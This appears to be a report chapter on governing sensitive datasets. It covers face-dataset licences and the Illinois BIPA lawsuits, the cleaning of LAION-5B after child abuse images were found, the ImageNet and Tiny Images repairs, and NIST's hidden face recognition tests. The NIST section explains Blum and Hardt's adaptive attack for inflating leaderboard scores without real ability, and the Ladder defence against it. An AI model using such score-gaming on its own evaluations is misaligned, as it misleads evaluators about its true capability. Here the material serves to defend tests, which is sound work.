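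Samadi's project was the sort of research IBM had in mind. Skrainka's is much harder to reconcile with a ban on commercial use, since helping a company choose a product to buy is a commercial task. The court didn't have to decide whether Skrainka had broken IBM's terms, and IBM was not the plaintiff. Samadi and Skrainka filled in the same questionnaire, and both got the data. IBM relied on what applicants said about themselves, and Merler had little to check it against.

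The copies were also hard to find afterwards. Microsoft found Samadi's on a server in New York, but could not establish where Skrainka had stored his, or whether he had saved one at all. The company first said that any copy in its cloud storage was probably in Texas and Illinois, then corrected this to Washington or California. Microsoft was being sued, so it had good reason to look carefully. If IBM had demanded that everyone delete the dataset, it would mostly have been unable to check that they had.

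### Licences and trained models

A ban on commercial use is even weaker once someone has trained a model on the data. Peng and colleagues found models trained on MS-Celeb-1M in 21 public code repositories. Only three included Microsoft's restriction to non-commercial research, while the other 18 had the models under licences that allow commercial use.

Some of the developers may not have thought about the licences, but there was also disagreement about what the rules were. A representative of PyTorch, a widely used programming tool, was less sure than the one from Keras that models are free of a dataset's licence. PyTorch's lawyers had advised that a model's weights might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but the representative called this a matter of comfort and said there was no answer they could publish. NIH uses almost the same word as "derivative" to reach the opposite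 conclusion, and restricts models trained on its genomic data.

A company that trains a commercial model on ImageNet would fairly clearly be breaking the terms, but it can get much the same benefit, with much less legal risk, by downloading a model that somebody else trained on ImageNet. A forum user whom Peng and colleagues quote pointed out that it isn't easy to prove which data a finished product was trained on.

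A dataset's creator can close part of the gap by stating in the licence what users may do with trained models. The Montreal Data License, a template for dataset terms, allows for this. Such a clause would settle many honest disagreements, but it wouldn't help a creator find the people who ignore the terms. A ban on commercial use also doesn't cover some of the users who worry critics most. Duke's licence forbade commercial use of its campus video, but a police force or an army could have used the video without breaking that rule.

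### The Illinois lawsuits

Illinois has an unusually strong biometric data law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. It requires private organisations to inform people and get a written release before obtaining a scan of their face geometry, and it bars those organisations from profiting from the data. According to Harvey, people can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one, so damages over a dataset of a million faces could be very large.

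Measurements taken from photographs can count as biometric identifiers under this law, though the photographs themselves don't. This was a particular problem for IBM, whose dataset was created to provide such measurements. Merler and colleagues wanted to help researchers check whether their training data covered the full range of human faces, which most datasets didn't come close to doing. In Labeled Faces in the Wild, for example, 77% of the faces were male and 81% had lighter skin. The IBM team therefore computed ten sets of measurements for each of about a million faces, including nose width, facial symmetry, skin colour and apparent age. They had taken more care than many teams by checking that every photograph had a Creative Commons licence, but this didn't address the privacy law.

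NBC News reported on the dataset in March 2019, and IBM stopped distributing it that year. In 2020 two Illinois photographers, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and four companies they accused of using the data: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst. The dataset included at least 61 of Vance's pictures and 24 of Janecyk's. Janecyk often photographed strangers on the streets of Chicago and didn't know most of their names, so probably no one could have obtained written releases from them.

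Microsoft and Amazon both won before Judge James Robart on 17 October 2022. The Illinois law applies only to events that happen "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. Vance and Janecyk argued that they lived there, had taken and uploaded the photographs there, and had been harmed there. Robart looked instead at what Microsoft had done. Its contractor had downloaded the data in Washington and its intern in New York, while Flickr, Yahoo and IBM had collected the photographs and measured the faces. Even an encrypted copy on a server in Chicago would have made no difference, because the relevant section covers obtaining biometric data, not storing them.

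The photographers also accused the companies of unjust enrichment, but this claim failed because there was no evidence that Microsoft had benefited from the face measurements, which neither Skrainka nor Samadi had wanted. Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment in Illinois BIPA Lawsuits Based on Extraterritoriality* gives a similar account of the Amazon case, in which people working with Amazon in Washington and Georgia had obtained the dataset and decided that it didn't suit their research.

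These rulings suggest that the Illinois law gives less protection once a dataset has been passed to companies in other states. Robart contrasted Microsoft with Facebook, which had scanned photographs that people in Illinois uploaded to its own service. A company that receives the same kind of measurements from someone else, in another state, faces much less legal risk. The rulings don't establish that the companies were entitled to the data, though. Robart did not need to decide whether the companies should have asked for consent, or whether a law can require consent from people nobody can identify.

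The other cases ended without a final ruling on whether anyone had broken the law. MLex's *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims* (2023) reports that the photographers agreed in May 2023 to drop their claims against IBM. The courts therefore never decided whether IBM could lawfully measure a million faces without asking. The case against FaceFirst also ended by agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies*.

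Google's case went on the longest. Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed it in March 2024 because the Illinois law did not apply. The photographers amended their complaint, and that December she let most of it go ahead, including the claim that Google should have obtained consent (Bloomberg Law, *Flickr Users Advance Google Privacy Suit Over IBM Photo Database*, 2024). The two sides settled on undisclosed terms in October 2025 (MLex, *Google reaches settlement in biometric privacy litigation over IBM data set*, 2025).

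It's hard to say who gained from the lawsuits. Microsoft spent more than two years in court over a dataset that a contractor rejected and a student looked at for half an hour. Its experience may lead some other companies to avoid face datasets made for research on bias, which would be a loss. But without the lawsuits, almost nothing would be known about how IBM's form worked or what happened to the copies.

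### Deleting models and banning scraping

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, has used a stronger remedy. Everalbum developed face recognition using photographs that people stored in its app, Ever. Its 2021 settlement with the FTC required it to delete photographs from inactive accounts, the numerical summaries it had made of people's faces, and any face recognition models or algorithms developed with its users' photographs.

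Including the models makes sense, because otherwise a company keeps most of what it gained from the photographs, as users of MS-Celeb-1M did. Such an order also gives companies a reason to check their training data before they spend money on a model.

But this was an unusually easy case for the FTC. It knew which company held the photographs and which models the company had built with them, and the company had misled its own customers. None of this is true of most people who downloaded MegaFace. Everalbum's AI division is also on the list of MegaFace requests, from January 2018, but the FTC ordered the company to delete only the models built with its own users' pictures. Harvey points out that the case didn't settle what companies may do with pictures from the open web.

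Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban is clearly aimed at businesses like Clearview AI, which collected billions of faces from websites so that its customers could look people up.

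The ban would probably not have stopped MegaFace or Diversity in Faces. The Act exempts AI systems developed solely for scientific research, and both teams could have made a good case that the exemption covered them. Europe's general data protection law still applies to scraped faces, and may matter more than the ban for a research dataset.

Clearview's American cases show how awkward it can be to remedy scraping after the fact. In March 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved a settlement of privacy claims against the company. Clearview didn't have enough money to pay everyone, so the people in its database got a claim on 23% of the company's value, which means they will receive more if Clearview does well.

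### Asking people first

Some creators let people remove themselves from a dataset. Nvidia offered this for Flickr-Faces-HQ, a set of 70,000 faces from Flickr that researchers use to train software to generate pictures of imaginary people. When Harvey checked, Nvidia had not removed any photographs, probably because few of the people pictured knew that the dataset existed. Harvey built a search page where Flickr users could look for their own pictures in several datasets, which is more useful than an opt-out they don't know about.

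Sony AI took a different approach with the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it published in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Sony paid the participants and obtained their consent to use their images in the benchmark. If participants later withdraw consent, they keep the payment, and Sony removes their images and tries to replace them.

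Asking people also produced better information. IBM had used software to guess each person's age and gender for its fairness dataset, and Merler and colleagues admitted that their age model was "not likely to be fair". Sony could ask participants for their age, pronouns and ancestry. Because they had agreed to take part, Sony could also publish much more detail about them than anyone could decently publish about strangers from Flickr.

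Users still download FHIBE, so it has some of the same weaknesses as the older datasets. Sony can remove a person's pictures from the version it distributes, but it depends on users to delete the copies they already have. The dataset's terms allow people to use the images to test for and reduce bias in systems, but not to train ordinary face recognition models. Somebody who ignored these terms would be about as hard to catch as the people who ignored Microsoft's.

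FHIBE is also very small, with about one image for every 320 in MegaFace. It has enough images for many tests of bias, so researchers who want to run those tests no longer have to rely on pictures of people who never consented. But it has far too few to train a modern face recognition system, and getting consent from hundreds of thousands of people and paying them would cost far more than downloading their photographs from Flickr.

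## LAION-5B: withdrawn, cleaned and reissued

LAION-5B was a list of links to more than five billion images on the web. In December 2023, a Stanford researcher reported that about a thousand of them were confirmed images of child sexual abuse. This flaw looked easier to remove than that of the Flickr and celebrity datasets, where almost nobody pictured had agreed to be included. LAION-5B's creators withdrew the list, took out the links to abuse images that they could identify, and reissued the rest eight months later.

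### A list of links

LAION, a non-profit organisation, wanted to make it easier for researchers to train large image models. It started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected the address of each image with its alt text, the short description a web page gives for people who can't see the image. LAION then used software to remove pairs where the text didn't match the image. It published the remaining addresses and alt text, with automatic estimates such as how likely each image was to be explicit.

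In its takedown statement, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". Anyone could download the list of links, but to train a model they had to fetch the pictures from the original websites. When a website deletes a picture, later downloads no longer include it, but people who have already fetched it still have their copies.

### What Stanford found

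The Stanford investigation began in September 2023 after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found a caption that appeared to describe child exploitation. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that somebody had already flagged a suspicious entry to Hugging Face in August 2022, and that a LAION engineer replied seven months later. In 2021, LAION's lead engineer had written in a public chat that the team had tried to remove such images but there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

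David Thiel, who led the study, couldn't look at the pictures because viewing or even searching for this material is a crime in the United States. He relied mainly on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from images. Child protection organisations keep lists of the hashes of known abuse images, so a researcher can check for a match without viewing the image. Thiel combined several kinds of matching with software that looks for abuse images that aren't on any list (Thiel, 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*). Much of the work used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture and compares it with known ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which may lawfully view the material, then checked the results.

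Thiel found 3,226 suspected CSAM entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), he had examined more than 32 million entries, or about half a percent of the list. He had started with the entries most likely to be illegal, so his count can't be scaled up to estimate the total for the whole list.

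The count is almost certainly too low. In an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that about 30% of the links he checked were already dead, and that some of those had probably led to abuse images that were used to train models while the links still worked. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found. Fortune (2023) adds that Stanford scanned only LAION's data for the report, so other public datasets may contain similar images.

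### Conflicting instructions

LAION took down LAION-5B and a smaller dataset, LAION-400M, on 19 December 2023. It called the removal temporary and urged everyone with a copy of LAION-5B to delete it or remove the suspect links.

LAION also complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist, one day before Stanford published them. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he hadn't contacted LAION. The complaint seems fair, since a few weeks' notice would have let LAION stop distributing the links sooner. But Stanford had reported the addresses to C3P and its American counterpart, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, so that they could get the pictures themselves taken offline. That probably helped the victims more than taking the list down sooner would have.

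People who held copies soon got conflicting advice. On 21 December the University of California told all its campuses to find out whether anyone had stored or used the dataset. In the Riverside campus notice, *Report the storage or usage of a corrupted research dataset (LAION-5B)*, Kramer (2024) told researchers to report any copy and stop using it, but not to try to delete it. A researcher who had already followed LAION's advice would have broken this rule. Riverside's security office had found no clear sign that anyone there had the dataset, but it had no list of downloads to check, so it had to ask everybody.

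### Removing links without publishing them

Simply reissuing LAION's list without the bad links would have been dangerous, because anyone with an old copy could have compared the two versions and identified the links to abuse images. Thiel had first hoped to clean the dataset, but he came to think that websites should stop hosting it, though perhaps researchers could keep some copies.

LAION got round this problem by comparing hashes instead of opening links. It obtained hashes from C3P, Thiel and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse images and gets them taken offline (LAION, 2024). It already had hashes for the images in its own dataset, computed in early 2023 so that nobody could secretly swap the picture at an address.

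| Source of the hashes | Image hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All sources, without double counting | – | 2,236 |

LAION hid these 2,236 links by removing about 65 million entries along with them, mostly ones that its software had rated as explicit and whose captions contained suspicious words. About one in 29,000 of the removed entries had matched a hash. A stricter version leaves out about 176 million entries, or 3% of the original, including most of the explicit images. LAION also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly exposing private information about children.

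LAION released the new dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024 and asked people still using the old one to switch. Those who had built derivatives of the old dataset could compare them with the new list and delete any links missing from it, without learning which links were illegal. Microsoft and Duke had offered no similar method to people who held derivatives of their datasets.

The terms of access are weaker. Applicants give their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION strongly advises against industrial use, but it released the dataset under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

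LAION was also too confident about its count. It called 2,236 an upper bound on the links to suspected abuse images and said that this refuted claims of many thousands. Many of the links were probably dead, as LAION pointed out. But its hashes match only exact copies of a file, so they would miss known pictures that somebody had resized or saved again, as well as any picture that nobody had reported. LAION removed what it could match, but Thiel's guess of two to five times his own count is still quite possible.

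### Tiny Images and ImageNet

Researchers at MIT and New York University had faced a similar decision in 2020 over their dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images, and withdrew it permanently. They had collected pictures from search engines for the nouns in WordNet, a database of English words, and stored them at 32 by 32 pixels. *Large image datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) drew attention to slurs among the nouns, and VentureBeat reported that nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with the same racial slur.

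The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reprints the withdrawal notice, which was clear, whereas Microsoft was silent about MS-Celeb-1M. The creators apologised, said the dataset would not return and asked people to delete their copies. They explained that the pictures were too numerous to inspect and so small that people would struggle to recognise what was in them.

Withdrawing Tiny Images went further than the critics had asked. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), recommends removing the offensive categories and keeping such datasets open to inspection, as Crawford and Paglen had urged. The slurs would have been fairly easy to remove because they were words on a list, but the creators' difficulty was with offensive pictures under harmless labels. The withdrawal probably did little harm to research, because CIFAR-10, a popular small dataset drawn from Tiny Images and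 labelled separately, stayed in use.

ImageNet also took its categories from WordNet, but its maintainers decided to repair it. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, had 12 graduate students review its 2,832 categories of people. The students flagged 1,593 as potentially offensive, and these contained about 600,000 pictures. Most of the others described things that a photograph can't show, such as being a philanthropist, and the researchers recommended keeping only 158. The ImageNet team (2021) announced that it had removed about 2,700 categories from the full dataset.

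ImageNet's maintainers removed pictures by category, so they missed some that also appeared elsewhere in the dataset. In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) found 25,593 images from the removed categories still in the dataset under other labels. For example, some pictures once labelled "lover" were now labelled "bosom".

Most researchers use a smaller version of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which describe people. But many of its pictures also show bystanders, who were not asked for permission. For *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, about 17% of the total, using face detection software and paid workers. They blurred the faces, then trained 15 image recognition models on the original pictures and again on the blurred ones.

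Blurring reduced accuracy only slightly. On average, a model's first guess was right for 70.0% of the original pictures and 69.4% of the blurred ones, and the share of pictures with the right answer among its top five guesses fell by 0.4 percentage points. The losses were much larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces, at 8.7 points for masks and 8.9 for harmonicas. When the team adapted the models to new tasks, those trained on blurred pictures did about as well as those trained on the originals. The team warned that blurring doesn't guarantee privacy, because people may still be recognisable by their height or clothes.

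In 2021 ImageNet's maintainers told VentureBeat that they planned to replace the unblurred pictures with the blurred ones. Luccioni and Crawford later found that the ImageNet website offered both.

### When cleaning is possible

LAION could clean its dataset because specialists had spent years listing the images it needed to remove. Images matching the lists were also rare, at about one entry in 2.6 million, and nobody legitimately needs them to train a model. Few other dual-use datasets have such lists. The students who cleaned ImageNet could at least read its labels, but the creators of Tiny Images didn't think people could reliably identify offensive pictures even by looking at them.

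Missing consent is much harder to fix by cleaning, because it affects nearly every image. Prabhu and Birhane list six large image collections, including ImageNet, and count no consensual images in any of them. Blurring faces is a reasonable compromise for a dataset meant to train software to recognize things like dogs and furniture, but it would have made MegaFace useless because that dataset was built for face recognition.

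Cleaning a dataset is also easier before release, when nobody has an older copy to compare with the cleaned one. Sensitive questions were removed from WMDP, a set of test questions about dangerous knowledge, before it was published. Thiel thought LAION could have filtered out every known abuse image while assembling its list if it had consulted a child safety organisation.

### Old copies, trained models and unlisted images

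The case of ImageNet suggests that many people will keep using the old version of a dataset after it has been repaired. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 models trained on the full ImageNet or versions of it. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 of the models were trained after it came out. Another 24 used the 2011 version, which was no longer on ImageNet's website but was still available elsewhere. Like the people who kept using the Duke data, these developers may just have wanted to compare their results with older ones. There is no similar count for Re-LAION-5B.

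Reissuing a dataset also doesn't change the models already trained on it, which Thiel thought caused most of the harm. By then, people had probably built thousands of other models from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator trained on part of LAION-5B, and many of these were made to produce explicit pictures. Stanford recommended that websites stop distributing versions without safeguards. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had released the model, removed it from Hugging Face at about the time of LAION's reissue. The removal didn't affect models that other people had already built from it.

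Cleaner data might not have stopped models from producing abuse images. Thiel's report, as quoted by 404 Media, concludes that the abuse images in the dataset probably had some influence on what the models produce, but not necessarily a drastic one, because a model can combine what it has learned about sex with what it has learned about children. Removing 2,236 links doesn't take away that ability. Thiel therefore wanted much larger changes, such as leaving out all explicit images or all pictures of children, much as some developers of biological models leave out whole groups of viruses. LAION's stricter version goes some way towards this. Hash matching is still worth doing because victims don't want pictures of their abuse used to train anything.

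The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, though that can't show how much any one dataset contributed. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release, describes a way to test a model for harmful abilities without making it produce illegal images. This may soon help websites that host models decide which ones to remove.

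Finding abuse images that aren't on any list requires software that analyses the pictures themselves. Thiel used a tool of this kind from the child safety organisation Thorn, and OpenAI (2026) described its own in November 2026. These tools make mistakes, so someone with legal permission still has to check the images they flag.

In August 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued xAI, alleging that it had trained its chatbot Grok on child abuse images (Tech Times UK's *Grok Allegedly Trained on Child Abuse Images* (2026)). The newsletter Independent Thought (2026), quoting Ars Technica, reports that child protection organisations had already hashed the images of her abuse. If xAI did train on those images, checking its data against hash lists should have caught at least some of them. The claim is unproven, and because outsiders can't inspect the training data, she may need a court to make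 xAI disclose what it used.

Thiel told Hendrix that he could study LAION-5B only because its creators had been open about their data. He favoured requiring other developers to let outsiders audit their datasets. He said that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved somewhat, but that some of the change had also meant the developers were less open about how they trained them.

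## NIST face recognition tests: the images stay hidden and the software is sent in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition software on millions of photographs that developers never see. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own computers and publishes the error rates. Unlike LAION, Microsoft and Duke, NIST does not release its main test photographs, but its tests have still produced some of the best public evidence on how accurate face recognition is and which people it works less well for.

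### Sending in the software

NIST ran these tests as the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when it split them into two programmes, according to Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) covers software that identifies people, and the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) covers software that analyses images for other purposes, such as judging their quality.

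FRTE has two main tests. In the 1:1 test, the software decides whether two photographs show the same person, as a passport gate does. In the 1:N test, it searches a large collection of photographs for the person in a new one, as police do with a picture of a suspect.

To enter, a developer signs an agreement, adapts its software to NIST's published programming interface, runs it on a small validation package and sends NIST the software and its output in encrypted form. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the instructions for a test on video. NIST checks that the software gives the same answers on its machines as on the developer's, then times it, runs the full test and publishes a report. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* rules out anonymous entries, so a company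 can't hide a poor result.

The software may not learn from the test photographs. It also may not contact a server, because it could then send the photographs to its developer. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, warn that if NIST catches a program trying to connect to anything, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete its reports.

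Developers may submit software to each of the main tests once every four calendar months (NIST, *Face Technology Evaluations*, 2016, updated in 2025). Grother and colleagues explain that the limit saves computing resources and slows down developers who would tune their software to the test data. In October 2026 NIST added a requirement that new participants in the 1:N test first reach a minimum accuracy on the 1:1 test (Singal, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*, 2026).

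Biometric Update counted 814 submissions to the 1:1 test from 296 developers between 2017 and September 2022, and 369 to the 1:N test from 105 developers between 2018 and September 2022. Its later figures cover only the current rankings. *New algorithms shuffle NIST 1:N facial recognition leaderboard* reports more than 150 algorithms in the 1:N ranking in November 2024. For 1:1, *Japan’s tech giants, Facephi, Innovatrics climb NIST face biometrics ranks* reports 390 in one category in March 2025, and Biometric Update put the number at more than 350 a year later. These lower figures don't show that interest has fallen since 2022, because NIST normally runs only each developer's two latest algorithms on new data, and older ones drop out.

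In a March 2026 entry, for example, the company Iris ID ranked 112th in a category that compares border photographs with each other. Its software missed 1.08% of true matches at a setting where it would wrongly match about one in a million pairs of different people.

### Photographs that stay where they are

Most of the photographs come from government records. NIST (2019) lists four kinds for the 1:1 test: visa photographs, police mugshots, child exploitation images and "wild" images (ordinary photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions). Other NIST tests have used photographs from border crossings and immigration applications. The main collection for the 2018 1:N test had 26.6 million photographs of 12.3 million people, about eight times as many photographs as MegaFace (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*).

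NIST calls these collections "sequestered", meaning that developers can't use them for training or testing. It conceded that one set of images from the internet, used in the 1:N test, was "not truly sequestered", although developers didn't know which pictures were in it. A company that had collected faces from the web could have trained on some of the same pictures without realising it.

For the other collections, the arrangement prevents the images from spreading as the Duke video did. Developers don't have the files, so they can't repost them, crop them into a new dataset or train a model on them. NIST also doesn't need to ask anyone to delete copies if it stops using a collection.

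Developers still need photographs to train their software on, and the NIST tests don't supply them. When developers asked for sample images, Grother and colleagues directed them to some public datasets, including Labeled Faces in the Wild, and added that wild images "can be obtained in volume from social media e.g. flickr". They published this answer in November 2019, a few weeks after the *New York Times* story about MegaFace. Hiding the test photographs therefore protects only the people in them, not the people whose pictures developers train on. A public ranking may even increase the demand for training photographs, since companies compete for places on it.

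The tests also help whoever enters them. CloudWalk, which the *New York Times* had named as a supplier to Chinese police, was still among the most accurate developers in the March 2026 results. NIST checks that an entrant is a real organisation, but under the rules that Grother and colleagues set out, entrants don't have to say what their software is for. A company that sells surveillance systems can therefore get a free, credible measurement of its product and use it to improve or advertise that product.

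### The FERET collection

NIST's series of tests goes back to FERET, a face recognition programme that the US Department of Defense funded in the 1990s. The FERET team took some 14,000 pictures of about 1,200 people. It gave researchers part of the collection to develop their methods and withheld the rest for testing. NIST later distributed FERET photographs to researchers who applied for them.

Researchers with the FERET photographs could look at the faces their program got wrong and try to work out why. They could also repeat each other's experiments without asking the government to run anything. But a developer who has the test photographs can keep adjusting a program until it does well on those faces, so a high score gradually becomes a less reliable measure of how well the program recognizes other faces.

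In the newer tests, NIST keeps the photographs private, which makes the scores harder to game but prevents outsiders from inspecting individual errors. This was probably the right choice for visa photographs and mugshots, because NIST could hardly have sent millions of them to any company that applied.

### What the published scores revealed

In December 2019 NIST published a study of how error rates differ by sex, age and race. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people (NIST, 2019). NIST announced that most of the algorithms performed differently for different groups. Scientific American reported that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. In database searches, most picked out the wrong person more often for Black women than for other groups. A false match in a police search can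 make an innocent person a suspect.

Outsiders then used NIST's own figures to argue about the results. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, replied that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small" differences between groups. ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020) points out that NIST tests software from anyone who sends it in, so the average includes some poor products. This is a fair point and is compatible with NIST's finding about the majority of algorithms, but it is reassuring only if police forces and airports buy the best ones. Buyers can at least check how an algorithm performed, because NIST publishes the results under each developer's name.

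Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that the differences were still there in September 2026.

The 2019 study is good evidence that bias research doesn't always require handing out photographs. The team that built Racial Faces in the Wild had sent its pictures to Megvii. NIST tested far more people without giving their photographs to any company. Only the mugshots came with a record of race, so NIST had to rely on country of birth for the other collections. Outsiders can criticise the use of country of birth, but they can't relabel the photographs and run the study again.

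### How scores leak information

Even when the photographs stay hidden, every score reveals a little about the right answers. A developer who gets enough scores can use them to do better on the test without getting any better at recognising faces.

If a developer chooses all its submissions to a test in advance, luck can distort the scores only slightly. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the standard bound. For k submissions and n test items, the chance that any score is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). With 100 submissions and 10,000 items, there is at least a 95% probability that every score is within about 0.02 of the true accuracy. The possible error grows very slowly as submissions are added, roughly as √(ln k / n).

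The bound no longer holds if the developer uses earlier scores to choose the next submission. Blum and Hardt show this with a simple attack on a test of n yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits k lists of random answers, keeps the lists that got at least half the answers right, and then answers each question the way most of the kept lists did. Each kept list beats chance by only about 1/√n. The majority vote multiplies that advantage by roughly √k, so the final score is too high by an amount proportional to √(k/n). The attacker still knows nothing about the subject and would get only about half of any new questions right.

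The table compares the two rates of growth for a test with 10,000 items. The last column roughly estimates how much the attack would add to a score of 0.50, based on how lucky the kept lists would be on average.

| Submissions (k) | Chosen in advance: √(ln k / n) | Adapted to earlier scores: √(k/n) | Estimated gain from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
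| 10,000 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

With 100 submissions, the formulas give about 0.10 for adapted submissions and 0.02 for fixed ones. The expected error is lower than 0.10 because Blum and Hardt's result leaves out a constant, which is about 0.2 for this attack. An attacker with 100 submissions would therefore get only from 50% to roughly 52%. With 10,000 submissions, the same attacker would reach about 71%, whereas the best of 10,000 random lists chosen in advance would score about 52%.

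Rounding the scores doesn't help much. Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places, but Blum and Hardt's proof holds for any rounding finer than 1/√n, which is one percentage point for 10,000 items.

They propose a method, the Ladder, that publishes a new score only when it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. For n items and k submissions, its worst-case error grows as the cube root of ln(kn)/n. With 10,000 items and 100 submissions, that is 0.11, ignoring constant factors, so the guarantee is no better than the 0.10 for ordinary scoring. At 10,000 submissions it is 0.12, compared with 1 for ordinary scoring. In a simulated attack, the Ladder did better than its guarantee suggests, with errors no larger than one would expect by chance.

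Competitors can weaken the Ladder by opening several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy rises in proportion to the number of accounts. NIST makes it harder to enter under many names by requiring developers to write from an organisation's own email address and to have a real presence on the web.

Most competitors aren't trying to attack the test. Blum and Hardt looked at 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found very little overfitting. They suggest this is because someone who checks only whether a new version clearly beats the old one is already more or less following the Ladder.

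The four-month limit makes a deliberate attack on NIST's tests impractical. A developer can make three submissions a year to each test, so 100 submissions would take more than 33 years. An evaluator of language models that accepted two submissions a week would receive 100 from a single developer within a year. This calculation slightly overstates NIST's protection, because its reports give separate error rates for different kinds of photographs and groups of people, so each submission reveals more than a single score would. NIST also gave developers technical feedback between the phases of its 2018 test. But unlike Kaggle's competitors, developers can't see the test items, and NIST's collections are far larger than 10,000 photographs. Developers slowly tuning their software to the kinds of pictures NIST uses seems a more realistic worry than anyone reconstructing the answers.

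### People who never agreed to take part

The researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised NIST in *Slate* in 2019 for using photographs of people who had not consented. They drew on public documents and freedom-of-information requests. According to Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals*, they found that the tests used pictures of exploited children, visa applicants, travellers boarding aircraft, people who had been arrested and people who had died.

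They also objected that NIST gives some photographs away. The Multiple Encounter Dataset, which anyone can download, contains mugshots supplied by the FBI of people who had not yet stood trial, and pictures of people who have since died. By the researchers' count, 47.5% of the photographs show Black people, who made up 12.6% of the US population. This is the hardest part of the criticism to answer, because NIST published these photographs but keeps the images in its hidden tests private. Grother and colleagues also listed the dataset among those they recommended to developers who wanted sample images.

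NIST's media director, Jennifer Huergo, replied that other agencies had collected the data "per their respective missions" and that NIST had used it in line with rules protecting human subjects. She said the Department of Homeland Security kept the facial data from a test for child exploitation investigations, and that "none of that data has ever been transferred to NIST".

Huergo's reply covers who holds the pictures and whether NIST followed the rules, but it doesn't answer the complaint about consent. A visa applicant has little choice about being photographed, and probably doesn't expect the picture to help companies improve their products. Hiding the photographs makes strangers much less likely to see or misuse them, but the people in them still have no say in how they are used.

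The abuse images are a more difficult case. Investigators want software that can recognise the same child in different pictures. Ordinary portraits are a poor test of this because children in the abuse images may be lying down or partly hidden. Developers can't lawfully hold these images, so their software can only be tested where the images are already kept. Asking the victims for consent could require finding people whom nobody has identified yet. There is a good argument for running this test without consent, but it doesn't cover ranking commercial products on visa photographs.

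Keyes, Stevens and Wernimont concluded that ethicists and advocates for the affected groups should write the rules for face recognition, rather than NIST, which some in Congress had suggested. Their case is fairly strong, because NIST depends on other agencies' photographs and so has an interest in keeping them available.

### What the arrangement costs

A hidden test needs a host that developers trust with valuable software, government agencies trust with sensitive records, and the public trusts to report the results. Few organisations other than a national agency could earn all three kinds of trust, and hardly any could assemble photographs of 12 million people.

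This kind of testing depends on the host staying in operation. NIST suspended its face and iris tests from early August to 8 September 2025 to update its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. That autumn, NIST's website carried a notice that most pages were not being updated because government funding had lapsed. Researchers with their own copy of a dataset can keep testing during such interruptions. NIST doesn't charge developers, so taxpayers pay for the machines and staff.

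Because the images stay hidden, outside researchers can't examine individual mistakes. A missed match might come from a blurred photograph, a record filed under the wrong name or a weakness in the software, and the published error rate doesn't distinguish between them. NIST's staff can examine the pictures, but everyone else has to rely on what NIST chooses to report.

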